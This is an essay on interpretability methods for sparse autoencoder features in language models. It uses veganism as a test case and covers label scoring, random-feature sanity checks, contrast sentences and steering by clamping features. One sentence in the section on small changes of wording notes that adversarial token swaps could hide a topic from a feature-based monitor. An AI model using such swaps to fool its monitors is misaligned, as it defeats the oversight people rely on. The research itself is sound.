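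Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages about vegan baking, in a collection with 400 other passages about vegan food. The description "vegan food" would cover all 500, giving 100% recall but only 20% precision. "Vegan chocolate cake" might cover 30 of the 100 and nothing else, giving 100% precision but only 30% recall. One common scoring method has a model predict each token's activation and measures how well the predictions correlate with the real values. According to EleutherAI, this method favours recall, so it penalises overly broad descriptions only lightly.

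*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced five scoring methods that need less compute. One is based on the effect of changing the feature, rather than on the text that activates it. In the kind of test that needs the least compute, the judge only has to say which of several passages activate the feature.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) objects that current description methods lack robustness and assume that each unit encodes a single concept. Under that assumption, which better scoring can't correct, a feature that responded to two unrelated things would get a label for one of them or a vague phrase covering both.

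Labels on Neuronpedia show both problems. For one feature in Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia lists descriptions from three labelling models. Two concern green products and technology, but the third concerns words such as "should" and "means" that introduce recommendations or definitions. For another feature in the same model, one description is "proper nouns and specific items", while a second, from a different labelling model, is about names of pungent ingredients such as scallions, chives and garlic. If the second description is right, the first is so broad that a search for cookery features would miss this one.

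### Vegan-related features in open models

Neuronpedia's catalogue is the best place to see real vegan-related features. For each feature, it gives labels, the density (the share of tokens on which the feature is active), and a list of tokens that the feature promotes.

Promoted tokens are the tokens a feature's direction would make more likely if no later layer intervened. A language model ends its computation by multiplying the residual stream by a set of output weights, which gives a score for every token it could write next. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the same weights shows which tokens the feature promotes. These tokens are a clue to how the feature affects the output, but only an indirect clue to what activates it. They are least reliable for features in early layers, because so many later layers can change the result.

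The last column gives the closest of the four earlier readings (the word, the food, the principle or animal welfare). These are provisional judgements based on labels, densities and promoted tokens, and a proper sample of activating text could show any of them to be wrong.

| Model and layer | Label | Density | Some promoted tokens | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1 | "words related to veganism" | 0.010% | "vegan", "vegetarian", "Nadu" | word |
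| GPT-2 small, 2 | "mentions of vegan-related terms and products" | 0.010% | "vegan", "Nadu", "istani" | word |
| Gemma 2B, 10 | "references to veganism and cruelty-free products" | 0.032% | "Juf", "ftu", "increa" | word or principle |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5 | "terms related to vegan and plant-based dietary practices" | 0.494% | "vegan", "gluten", "veggie" | food |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | "references to vegan and vegetarian food options" | 0.175% | "vegan", "alternative" | food |
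| Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | "terms related to veganism and vegetarianism" | 0.013% | "vegan", "animal", "ethical", "lifestyle" | possibly principle |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 21 | "mentions of ethical concerns and practices related to animal-derived products" | 0.034% | "leather", "hides", "suede" | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 26 | "references to veganism and plant-based diets" | 0.015% | "-friendly", "uary", "ism" | word |
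| Llama 3.1 8B, 29 | "references to animal welfare and ethical treatment of animals" | 0.097% | "animal", "cruelty", "slaughter" | animal welfare |
| Gemma 3 12B, 12 | "plant-based foods and vehicles" | 0.210% | "vegans", "vegetarians", "casein" | food |
| Gemma 3 27B, 16 | "vegan options and substitutes" | 0.001% | comma, bracket, slash | food |

GPT-2 small is the weakest guide to a production model. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it has only about 124 million parameters. The vector that Neuronpedia uses for the layer 1 feature has passed through just one layer, so it can reflect little of the surrounding text, and a feature there is likely to respond to the word itself. The layer 2 feature on Neuronpedia is probably the same direction one layer later. Both features make odd fragments such as "Nadu" and "istani" more likely and "Fargo" less likely.

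A feature's label can overstate what the feature detects. Neuronpedia labels one GPT-2 feature "keywords related to vegetarianism and dietary choices", but the feature comes from before the first layer, where the vector holds only the token itself and its position. It is therefore a surface feature and cannot respond to anything a writer says about diet. Its promoted tokens include "veget", "vegetation" and "Vegeta", the name of a cartoon character.

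The Gemma 2B feature sounds more promising, because "cruelty-free" suggests a moral motive and products other than food. But "vegan and cruelty-free" is a stock phrase on shampoo bottles, so a feature for that phrase could get the same label. The promoted tokens listed on Neuronpedia don't help, since they are mostly word fragments such as "reluct" and "maneu". Looking for passages about wool or zoos among the texts that moderately activate the feature would be a good way to tell whether it represents veganism or just the phrase.

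The contrast is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The layer 29 feature on Neuronpedia promotes "animal", "cruelty", "slaughter" and "factory", and its ten most promoted tokens don't include "vegan". Its label and these tokens both point to animal welfare. Neuronpedia labels the layer 26 feature as veganism and plant-based diets, but the tokens this feature promotes could follow the word "vegan": "-friendly", "ism", "options" and the "uary" of "Veganuary". It also makes "vegetables" and "potatoes" less likely. It is probably active on the word "vegan" itself and helps the model finish the phrase.

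The layer 21 feature has the label closest to the Vegan Society's definition and would rank first in a search of the labels for the ethic. But the tokens Neuronpedia lists for it are "leather", "hides", "suede" and "saddle". It looks like a feature for leather whose examples happened to include some complaints about the leather trade. The best candidate for the ethic is the layer 17 feature with the duller label, because Neuronpedia lists "ethical", "lifestyle" and "conversion" among its promoted tokens. However, the same list includes "vegetarian" and "protein", and all the effects are small.

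A feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, can suggest that its label is too narrow. According to Neuronpedia, the Gemma 2 2B feature at layer 5 is active on 0.494% of tokens, or about one in 200. That is 26 to 49 times as often as the vegan features in GPT-2. If vegan-related words made up 0.02% of the text, they would account for at most 4% of the places where this feature is active. The feature may stay active through whole passages about vegan food, or most of its activity may be weak and concern something else. It also promotes "gluten", which suggests that it responds to special diets in general. Neuronpedia lists another feature, at layer 13, that sounds narrower. It promotes "alternative" as well as "vegan", which would fit text about substitutes for meat and milk.

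The Gemma 3 features come from newer models that Google trained for chat, and Neuronpedia's displays for them use chatbot conversations, which is closer to how people use a production model. But the labels are no better. Neuronpedia's label "plant-based foods and vehicles" may mean that the feature combines two concepts, or that the labelling model used one phrase to cover a few stray examples. The 27B model's feature is active on only one token in 100,000, and the tokens Neuronpedia lists as promoted are mostly punctuation. Nobody had scored its label.

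Agreement between labels isn't strong evidence either. For a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia has labels from three language models, and all three mention vegan and vegetarian diets or close equivalents. If the three models were given similar top examples, their labels would share any bias in those examples. The feature also promotes the Spanish word "vegano". This is more informative because it suggests that the feature isn't tied to one English spelling, but it doesn't distinguish vegan food from vegan ethics.

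### High scores from random features

A high score for a label doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models, and on versions of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, the usual scores were similar for both. Even a random network preserves some of the patterns in text. It computes different numbers for "vegan" and "brakes", for example, so a feature could respond to one of them and get a sensible label.

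Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, and compared normal training with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
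- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature stays random, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.

To score labels, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random live features from each autoencoder. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths, and the other half were random passages that didn't. The descriptions scored an average of 0.90 for the normally trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

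The restricted versions also came close to normal training on other tests. Using the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, gave an accuracy of 0.72 with normal training and 0.69 with the best frozen version. On a test of editing facts, such as which country Paris is in, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. The gap in explained variance was larger, at 0.79 against 0.85.

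The match between 0.88 and 0.90 is less damaging than it seems, because soft-frozen features can still learn. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in another direction. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions would typically overlap by only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature could therefore overlap with a real concept about 29 times as much as a random direction typically would. Its encoder can also learn when the feature should be active, which is what the labels describe.

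The frozen encoder is a stricter test of labels because each feature's activity depends on a random direction and a threshold. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. So a researcher who picked a random direction in a trained model would have a fair chance of finding a plausible description for it, but that description would seldom be as accurate as the average trained feature's.

The label scores also come from a single training run. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the other measurements with three random seeds. Across models, layers and restricted versions, normal training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and explicitly say it is not a verdict against the method.

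Their other experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that a dictionary contains the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four recent kinds of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. The experiment didn't include the older design used for Sonnet's autoencoders, and real activations are less tidy than artificial ones. But if real dictionaries have the same bias, a dictionary could have a good feature for vegan food and only an imprecise one for the much rarer ethic.

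For veganism, the most serious weakness of these label scores is the choice of passages that don't activate the feature. Random web text rarely concerns veganism, so a judge given almost any label that mentions it will correctly reject those passages. For example, a feature that tracks only the word "vegan" could be wrongly labelled "moral objections to using animals". The judge might accept 40 of the 50 activating passages, because text containing the word often hints at such objections, and would reject all 50 random ones. The wrong label would then score 0.90, the same as the average for the trained autoencoder. Replacing the random passages with moral arguments against using animals that don't contain the word "vegan" would expose the mistake, because the judge would accept them but the feature would not activate.

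## Tests that separate the concept from its words

Reading the text that activates a feature often doesn't show whether the feature responds to the word "vegan" or to the ethic behind it. A more direct test is to write sentences that contain one without the other, run them through the model and record where the candidate feature is active.

### Crossing the word with the concept

The basic design sorts sentences by whether they contain the word and whether they express the concept. These examples are invented, and no one has run them through a model.

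| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Word present** | "Leila is vegan, because she thinks farming animals is wrong." | "Leila plays through a Vegan, a brand of amplifier from the 1970s." |
| **Word absent** | "Sam refuses honey and wool, because he thinks bees and sheep owe us nothing." | "Sam refuses honey and wool, because both bring him out in a rash." |

A feature for the word should be active on both sentences about Leila, while a feature for the ethic should be active on both sentences in the left column. Either feature should therefore be active on the sentence about farming animals, and a researcher probably finds text like this first in a web sample. The sentences about the amplifier and Sam's view of bees and sheep are more useful, because the two explanations make opposite predictions about each.

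The two sentences about Sam are identical up to "because". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations up to that point are identical too, and any difference must come from the reason he gives. If the feature is active on "honey" in both sentences and its activations don't differ after "because", it probably responds to animal products or to refusing things.

The test needs several sentences of each kind, varied in wording, length and subject, so that a feature for a stock phrase such as "not ours to use" can't pass. It also helps if someone who hasn't seen the activations decides which sentences express the concept, because anyone who has seen them may be tempted to relabel the sentences that don't fit.

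### Near neighbours, negation and translation

The rash is an easy case to reject. Harder negatives share part of the concept:

| Invented sentence | What it tests | Should a feature for the ethic be active? |
|---|---|---|
| "Priya gave up meat for the animals' sake but loves a cheese omelette." | vegetarianism | perhaps weakly |
| "Daniel keeps kosher, so he never has milk with meat." | dietary rules based on principle | no |
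| "Milk gives Grace cramps, so she orders oat milk." | lactose intolerance | no |
| "Omar isn't vegan and sees nothing wrong with leather." | negation | yes |
| "Jonas trägt keine Wolle, weil er Schafe nicht ausbeuten will." | German ("Jonas doesn't wear wool, because he doesn't want to exploit sheep") | yes |

Daniel is a useful control because he avoids certain foods on principle, but that principle is unrelated to whether people may use animals. A feature active on both his sentence and Sam's might represent moral or religious rules about consumption.

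Omar's sentence, like the beekeeper's mockery, is about veganism but doesn't support it. A feature that is inactive on Omar's sentence but active on Leila's might represent people who are vegan, which is a narrower concept than veganism.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes 50 sentences of each of six kinds and counts the feature as active on a sentence if its strength exceeds a fixed threshold at any token. Only the cookery sentences mention plant-based food. The counts are invented. The last four columns show what a perfect feature of each type would score.

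| Kind of sentence | Active, out of 50 | Word "vegan" | Plant-based food | Avoidance on principle | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and ethic | 46 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ethic without the word | 31 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Word as a brand name | 4 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither, such as the rash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lentil recipes | 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bigger cages for hens | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

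The brand names show that the feature isn't just detecting the word, and the recipes show that it isn't just detecting the food. Its sensitivity, meaning how reliably it is active when the concept is present, is 77%. It is active on 92% of the sentences that contain the word but only 62% of those that don't, so it still seems to depend partly on the word.

Of the 83 sentences of the first four kinds that activate the feature, the ethic is present in 77, a specificity of 93%. Including the sentences about recipes and hens lowers this to 77 of 110, or 70%. Only the negatives changed, so a specificity figure means little unless the researcher says what the negatives were.

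The hen sentences may also mean that "avoidance on principle" is the wrong description. If the researcher called it "moral concern for animals" instead, those sentences would count as correct. Specificity would rise to 101 out of 110, or 92%, and sensitivity would fall to 101 out of 150, or 67%. These figures can't settle which description is better, but reading the 24 hen sentences might, especially if most of them mention slaughter and the other 26 mention only floor space.

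With only fifty sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the 62% is also wide, from about 48% to 74%. It doesn't account for whether the sentences are typical of how people write about the ethic.

The specificity also doesn't carry over to ordinary text, where the concept is far rarer than in the test. Suppose one web sentence in 10,000 expresses the ethic. In a million sentences, the feature would catch 77 of the 100 that do. If it were also active on 0.1% of the others, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and specificity would be about 7%. The designed test is good for choosing between descriptions, but estimating specificity on real text requires a sample of real activations.

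### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested one Sonnet feature in much this way, with computer code as the subject. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, in which someone had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right". A feature in the smallest dictionary became active at the misspelt variable and stayed active almost continuously. They then tried other inputs:

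| Input | Feature active? | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same typo in the languages C and Scheme | yes | something specific to Python |
| The same typo in English walking directions | no | typos in general |
| Division by zero in Python | yes | typos in code |
| A call asking a function to repeat a word −1 times | yes | typos in code |

They also found the feature active in the training text on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and assertions of false claims such as 1 == 2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and supported this by steering the feature. They didn't claim that it covers every error, and suspected that many features represent different kinds of error.

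The strength of this work is the order of the tests. At each step, the researchers took the most mundane remaining explanation and found an input for which it and the more interesting explanation predicted different results. They tested the surface form without the concept using a typo in English, which is equivalent to the Vegan amplifier, and the concept without the surface form using division by zero, which is equivalent to Sam's wool.

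The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the paper prints only one or two examples of each kind and gives no rates. The English example also differs from the Python examples in format, since it is a chat between a user and an assistant and they are interpreter sessions. This might partly explain why the feature didn't activate on the English example. A typo in a code comment would have been a closer control.

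An even cleaner test used a Sonnet feature for addition. The feature was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add two numbers, but not when it defined "bar" to multiply them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name "bar" has no mathematical meaning of its own, so the feature must depend on the earlier code.

The same test would work for veganism. In "Nadia thinks it wrong to raise animals for their skins. She handed back the jacket", the second sentence contains no words about ethics. Changing the first sentence to "Nadia thinks the sleeves are too long" leaves the second unchanged. If the feature were active on "jacket" only in the first version, neither that word nor the rest of its sentence could explain the difference.

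### Other languages and images

Translation removes the English word but keeps the concept. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

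This test rules out a feature that depends on English spelling. But the first sentence of an article about the bridge nearly always contains its name, so the test mostly shows that the feature responds to the name in many languages. A harder test would have been to describe a red suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay without naming it.

The difference matters more for veganism because German also uses the word "vegan" and Spanish has "vegano", so a feature for the word could easily respond in both languages. The translation test should use the sentence about Jonas and the wool.

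The bridge feature and the other three that Templeton and colleagues studied closely were also active on relevant images, even though the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. A photograph of a bridge usually contains no words, so this is good evidence that the bridge feature isn't purely verbal. Veganism is harder to photograph. A picture of a bowl of lentils shows the food but not the reason for eating it, a protest usually has placards with words on them, and someone refusing a wool coat for the sheep's sake looks the same as someone refusing it because they dislike the colour.

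### Measuring sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues checked the bridge feature's sensitivity only with the Wikipedia sentences, and they describe this check as basic. They found sensitivity hard to measure at scale because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. A person who is asked to write fifty sentences about vegans will probably mention tofu, cafés and animal cruelty but not gelatine capsules.

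They also point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its displays suggest. If a supposed veganism feature represents vegan parents and their children's school lunches, it will not activate on the Sam example, and the low score will show only that the description was wrong. They expect this problem to get worse as features become more abstract.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the problem by not using a description of the feature. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten with the strongest activation they can find. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

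They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that looked easiest to interpret failed to activate on at least half of the text that resembled their own examples.

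GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations of the feature's examples, so Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated ones. The annotators rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real passages, and called only one of the 62 "unrelated", so most of the failures seem to be good imitations that the feature missed.

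Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. In Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of about a million. One possible cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. The decline appeared in all seven autoencoder designs tested, and the older ReLU design, which Sonnet's dictionaries use, was consistently among the least sensitive. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many features as the largest one tested. That is a reason to expect Sonnet's features to miss some cases, though nobody has published a measurement.

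Their selection of features probably makes the averages look better than they should. They kept a feature only if it was active at least 15 times in two million tokens and if at least 90% of its examples still activated it when cut to ten tokens on either side of the active token. Of 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature dictionary, 2,061 passed both tests. A feature for the word "vegan" that was active on 0.010% of tokens would be active about 200 times, easily enough to pass the first test. A feature for the ethic might be too rare, or might need a longer passage to make the motive clear.

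This method also has a more basic limit, which is that it compares a feature with its own examples. If every example contains "vegan", every imitation probably will too, and a feature for the word could score a perfect 1.0. High sensitivity on this test shows that a feature responds consistently, but checking whether it responds to the ethic rather than the word requires sentences like the one about Sam.

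### How often a surface rule explains a feature

Before testing one candidate, it would help to know how many features in a typical dictionary respond to more than words and formatting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, estimated this for a recent open model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They drew 1,000 random features from each of several dictionaries of 65,536 and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge ten strong activations of each feature, each from a different document.

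A feature passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, boilerplate and named entities. In an ordinary dictionary, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% in a dictionary trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens.

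A feature with no recognisable pattern also fails, so the 83% of ordinary features that failed aren't necessarily all surface features. The standard is also strict about names. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature might well fail, since a named entity would explain most of its strongest examples. Still, the result suggests that a feature chosen by its label could easily turn out to track a phrase.

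For veganism, the census would identify a feature for the word itself, because the exact word would account for nearly all the examples. It wouldn't distinguish a feature for vegan food from one for vegan ethics, since both respond to meaning. The judge was also given only passages on which the feature was active, so it couldn't check whether removing the word would deactivate the feature.

Wang and colleagues did remove the words in a separate experiment, which is very close to the two-by-two design. They studied five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, where a writer revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each kind, they chose the best feature in each dictionary and tested it on 100 new passages and two rewrites of each passage. One rewrite kept the reasoning but removed telltale words such as "wait", and the other kept the words but removed the reasoning.

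The chunk-level feature detected 66% of passages that backtrack without the telltale words, while the features from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. If veganism behaves like backtracking, averaging over a passage might be a better way to find it, because the ethic often emerges over several sentences. However, averaging hides which token the feature responds to.

The comparison put the token-level features at a disadvantage, however. The rewrites removed or kept the words that most strongly activated the two token-level dictionaries, but didn't target the chunk-level dictionary's words in the same way. Wang and colleagues defend this as realistic, because people searching for examples of reasoning want to find those without the usual words. This design is reasonable for testing a search tool, but it makes the gap between 66% and 5% a poor measure of how much more the chunk-level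 feature depends on meaning.

Their combined score averages the share of wordless passages detected and the share of word-only passages correctly rejected. The ordinary token-level dictionary scored 46.6% across the five kinds of reasoning. A feature that was never active would score higher, at 50%, because it would detect none of the wordless passages and reject all of the word-only ones. A veganism test scored the same way would have the same problem, so it is better to report results for each kind of sentence separately.

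Test results also depend on how the researcher decides that a feature is "active". Wang and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents would pass it. When they rescored the same backtracking feature from the ordinary dictionary using averages over chunks and a new threshold, its detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its correct rejection rate on the word-only passages rose by 24 points.

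### One word with several meanings

Another kind of test keeps the word fixed and varies its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one of the pairs with different meanings, "space" is where astronauts walk in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other.

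They ran the pairs through GPT-2 small and checked which feature was most active at the shared word. A good dictionary should have the same top feature for both uses of the word when the meaning is the same, and different top features when the meaning differs. Both checks are needed because a dictionary with randomly active features would nearly always give different top features, and so would seem excellent at telling meanings apart.

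The features separated meanings better from around the sixth of the model's 12 layers onward. This supports the suspicion that the vegan features from GPT-2's first two layers respond mainly to the word. Accuracy also generally rose with dictionary size, up to about 64 features per dimension, and then levelled off.

"Vegan" would be a good word for such a test, since it can refer to a person's ethics, a recipe or someone from the star Vega. But Minegishi and colleagues compare only the most active feature in each sentence, and they acknowledge that it may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. A feature for the word "vegan" could rank first in all three sentences while a weaker feature for the ethic was active only in the sentence about ethics. For a particular candidate feature, it makes more sense to record how strongly it activates in each sentence than to check whether it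 ranks first.

### Small changes of wording

A feature for a concept should also stay active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini make 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They compared the most active features before and after the replacement, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

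Only 66% to 73% of the most active features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, across the five dictionaries tested. This is a problem for the search method that keeps only features active on every prompt, since it may discard some merely because one prompt has "cattle" where another has "cows".

The results for individual features were much better. Li and colleagues also followed small groups of the features that were most or least active on the original text. No synonym switched off any of the most active features or switched on any of the least active. This is reassuring for a feature that is strongly active on text about veganism, but less so for one that is only weakly active on Sam's refusal of wool, because a small drop would switch it off.

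Li and colleagues deliberately searched for the most disruptive replacement for a single token, and could switch many chosen features on or off while barely altering the language model's own activations. Someone writing naturally about wool is unlikely to use such a token by accident, but someone trying to hide a topic from a monitor could run the same search.

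## Evidence from turning the feature up and down

Activating text and contrast tests show when a feature is active, but not whether it affects what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and have no function. To test for an effect, a researcher can clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value while the model runs, and see whether the output changes. Intervening on a feature in this way is called steering.

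### How clamping works

Clamping takes place at the layer on which the researchers trained the autoencoder, which in Sonnet is halfway through the model. At each token:

1. The model runs as usual up to that layer and produces the residual stream vector **x**.
2. The autoencoder computes the strength of every feature and rebuilds the vector as **x̂**.
3. Subtracting the two gives the remainder, **r** = **x** − **x̂**, which is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild.
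4. The researcher replaces the chosen feature's strength with a value *v* and leaves all the other strengths alone.
5. The autoencoder decodes the new strengths, the researcher adds **r** back, and the remaining layers run on the result.

In the notation used for the autoencoder, the changed vector is:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (v - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + (v - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

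So clamping only moves the original vector along the feature's direction. If *v* equals the feature's natural strength, nothing changes. This is the reason for adding the remainder back. Without it, the later layers would receive only the reconstruction, and nobody could tell whether a change in the output came from the feature or from the missing part.

Templeton and colleagues set a feature to the same value at every token, in both the user's question and the model's answer. A feature that is normally active on a few words is then equally active on every token, including punctuation. They also use negative values, which the encoder never produces. A negative value subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction.

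Strengths here are multiples of the feature's maximum, which is its highest activation on the autoencoder's training text. Features differ in how strongly they activate, so an activation of 20 could be ordinary for one and extreme for another. A strength of 1× always matches the feature's own maximum.

Interesting results usually required setting a feature to strengths outside the range seen in the training text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they change one feature at a time, while ordinary text would activate several related features together. They mostly tried values between −10× and 10×. At around ±100×, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

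The earlier worked example shows why. The vector for the sentence about lentils was (3.1, 1.26, 1.68), and the feature for avoiding animal products on principle had a strength of 2.0. If the feature's maximum is 4, clamping it to 5× that maximum raises its strength to 20. This adds 18 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to the vector, which gives (3.1, 12.06, 16.08). The food component is still 3.1, but it falls from 83% of the vector's length to 15%. At 100× it would be under 1%, and the later layers would receive almost nothing except the clamped feature.

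The maximum is a convenient unit, but it isn't always reliable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe features in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that are far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any ordinary word. For such a feature, even 1× would be far above its activity on ordinary words.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet results

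Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet in the chat format that it normally uses, and in some cases on computer code.

| Feature | Strength | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | The model mentions a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Errors in code | 3× | The model invents an error message for correct code |
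| Errors in code | −5× | The model ignores a bug and gives the output of the corrected code |
| Addition | 5× | The model treats a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as adding them, and answers 3 |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2× | Asked who it is, the model answers that it is a person |

The question for the transit feature was how best to get to a grocery store down the street. Ronge and colleagues quote the model's answer as "Walk" without steering and "Walk across the bridge" with it.

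The researchers reused the Python function with the "rihgt" typo to test the code error feature at −5×. Sonnet normally predicts the error message that Python would print, but with the feature turned down it predicted the sum. When the researchers also added `>>>`, which marks a new line of code in Python, the model rewrote the function without the typo. They warn that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

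In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up online for 24 hours, under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic emphasized that it hadn't given the model hidden instructions to pretend to be a bridge or trained it on new examples. The demonstration is strong evidence that the feature affects the output. But the method is crude, because most answers mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

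### Whether steering confirms an interpretation

Templeton and colleagues consider these results compelling evidence for their interpretations of the features. They based those interpretations only on the text that activates the features, then steered the model in contexts where the features are normally inactive, and the effects still matched. The steered outputs are therefore a separate check on the interpretations.

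When turning a feature up has the effect its label predicts, that is good evidence that the label is related to the feature. It would be a strange coincidence if a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" from its activating text also made Sonnet claim to be that bridge. Such a match does much less to rule out a label that is only nearly right. The output "Walk across the bridge" fits a feature for transit infrastructure and one for bridges equally well.

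Another problem is that a language model reads its own output as it writes. A feature that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely could still lead to a story with fog and cars, because once those words are in the text, the model adds related details from its ordinary knowledge. In the same way, a feature for the word "vegan" could produce a whole paragraph about animal ethics. One check is to prevent the model from writing "vegan" or its variants while the feature is turned up. If the model still writes about animal ethics, the word can't be the cause.

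The code error results are better at ruling out alternatives. A feature for the text of error messages would also explain the invented error message and the missing message at −5×. It would not explain the rewritten function, which contains a corrected bug and no error message. However, that result also depends most on the details of the prompt.

Trying several strengths also makes a match easier to find. The researchers did this because the strength needed varies from feature to feature, but someone who tries ten strengths and reports the most striking output has ten chances to see what they expect. The evidence would be more convincing if the strengths and prompts were fixed in advance, the researchers counted how often the effect appeared, and someone who didn't know which feature was clamped judged the outputs.

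### Predictions for a veganism feature

The four readings of a candidate feature predict different effects from steering. The outputs in this table are invented, and the first three rows are for a steering strength at which the model still writes sensibly.

| Feature and prompt | Word "vegan" | Plant-based food | Avoidance on principle | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned up: "Give me a recipe for a birthday cake." | calls it a vegan cake, perhaps with butter in it | uses oat milk and oil | leaves out eggs and milk because animals aren't ours to use | asks for eggs from well-kept hens |
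| Turned up: "Which shoes should I buy for work?" | recommends "vegan shoes" | little change, or a digression about lunch | recommends canvas and objects to leather | asks how the cattle were treated |
| Turned up: "How do I reset my router?" | little change, or a stray "vegan" | little change | little change | little change |
| Turned down: "Why do vegans refuse honey?" | explains the ethic but avoids the word | explains the ethic but names no substitutes | gives reasons of taste or health | objects to taking the honey but doesn't mention harm to bees |

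A request for a recipe is the least useful prompt for telling a feature for the ethic of veganism from one for vegan food, though it is the obvious one to try first. Suppose turning up the ethic feature would produce a cake without eggs or milk 90% of the time, and turning up the food feature would do so 95% of the time. Seeing such a cake would hardly change the odds between them. If turning up the ethic feature led to an objection to leather shoes 70% of the time, and turning up the food feature did so only 5% of the time, seeing that objection would multiply the odds in favour of the ethic by 14.

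The router question is a control. If the model answers it by talking about dairy farming, the feature is probably turned up too high, and the answer about shoes is weaker evidence than it seems.

Turning up a feature that is active on both the pamphlet and the butcher's rant could make the model defend vegans or mock them. Either result would fit a feature for veganism, so none of the predictions depends on the model becoming pro-vegan.

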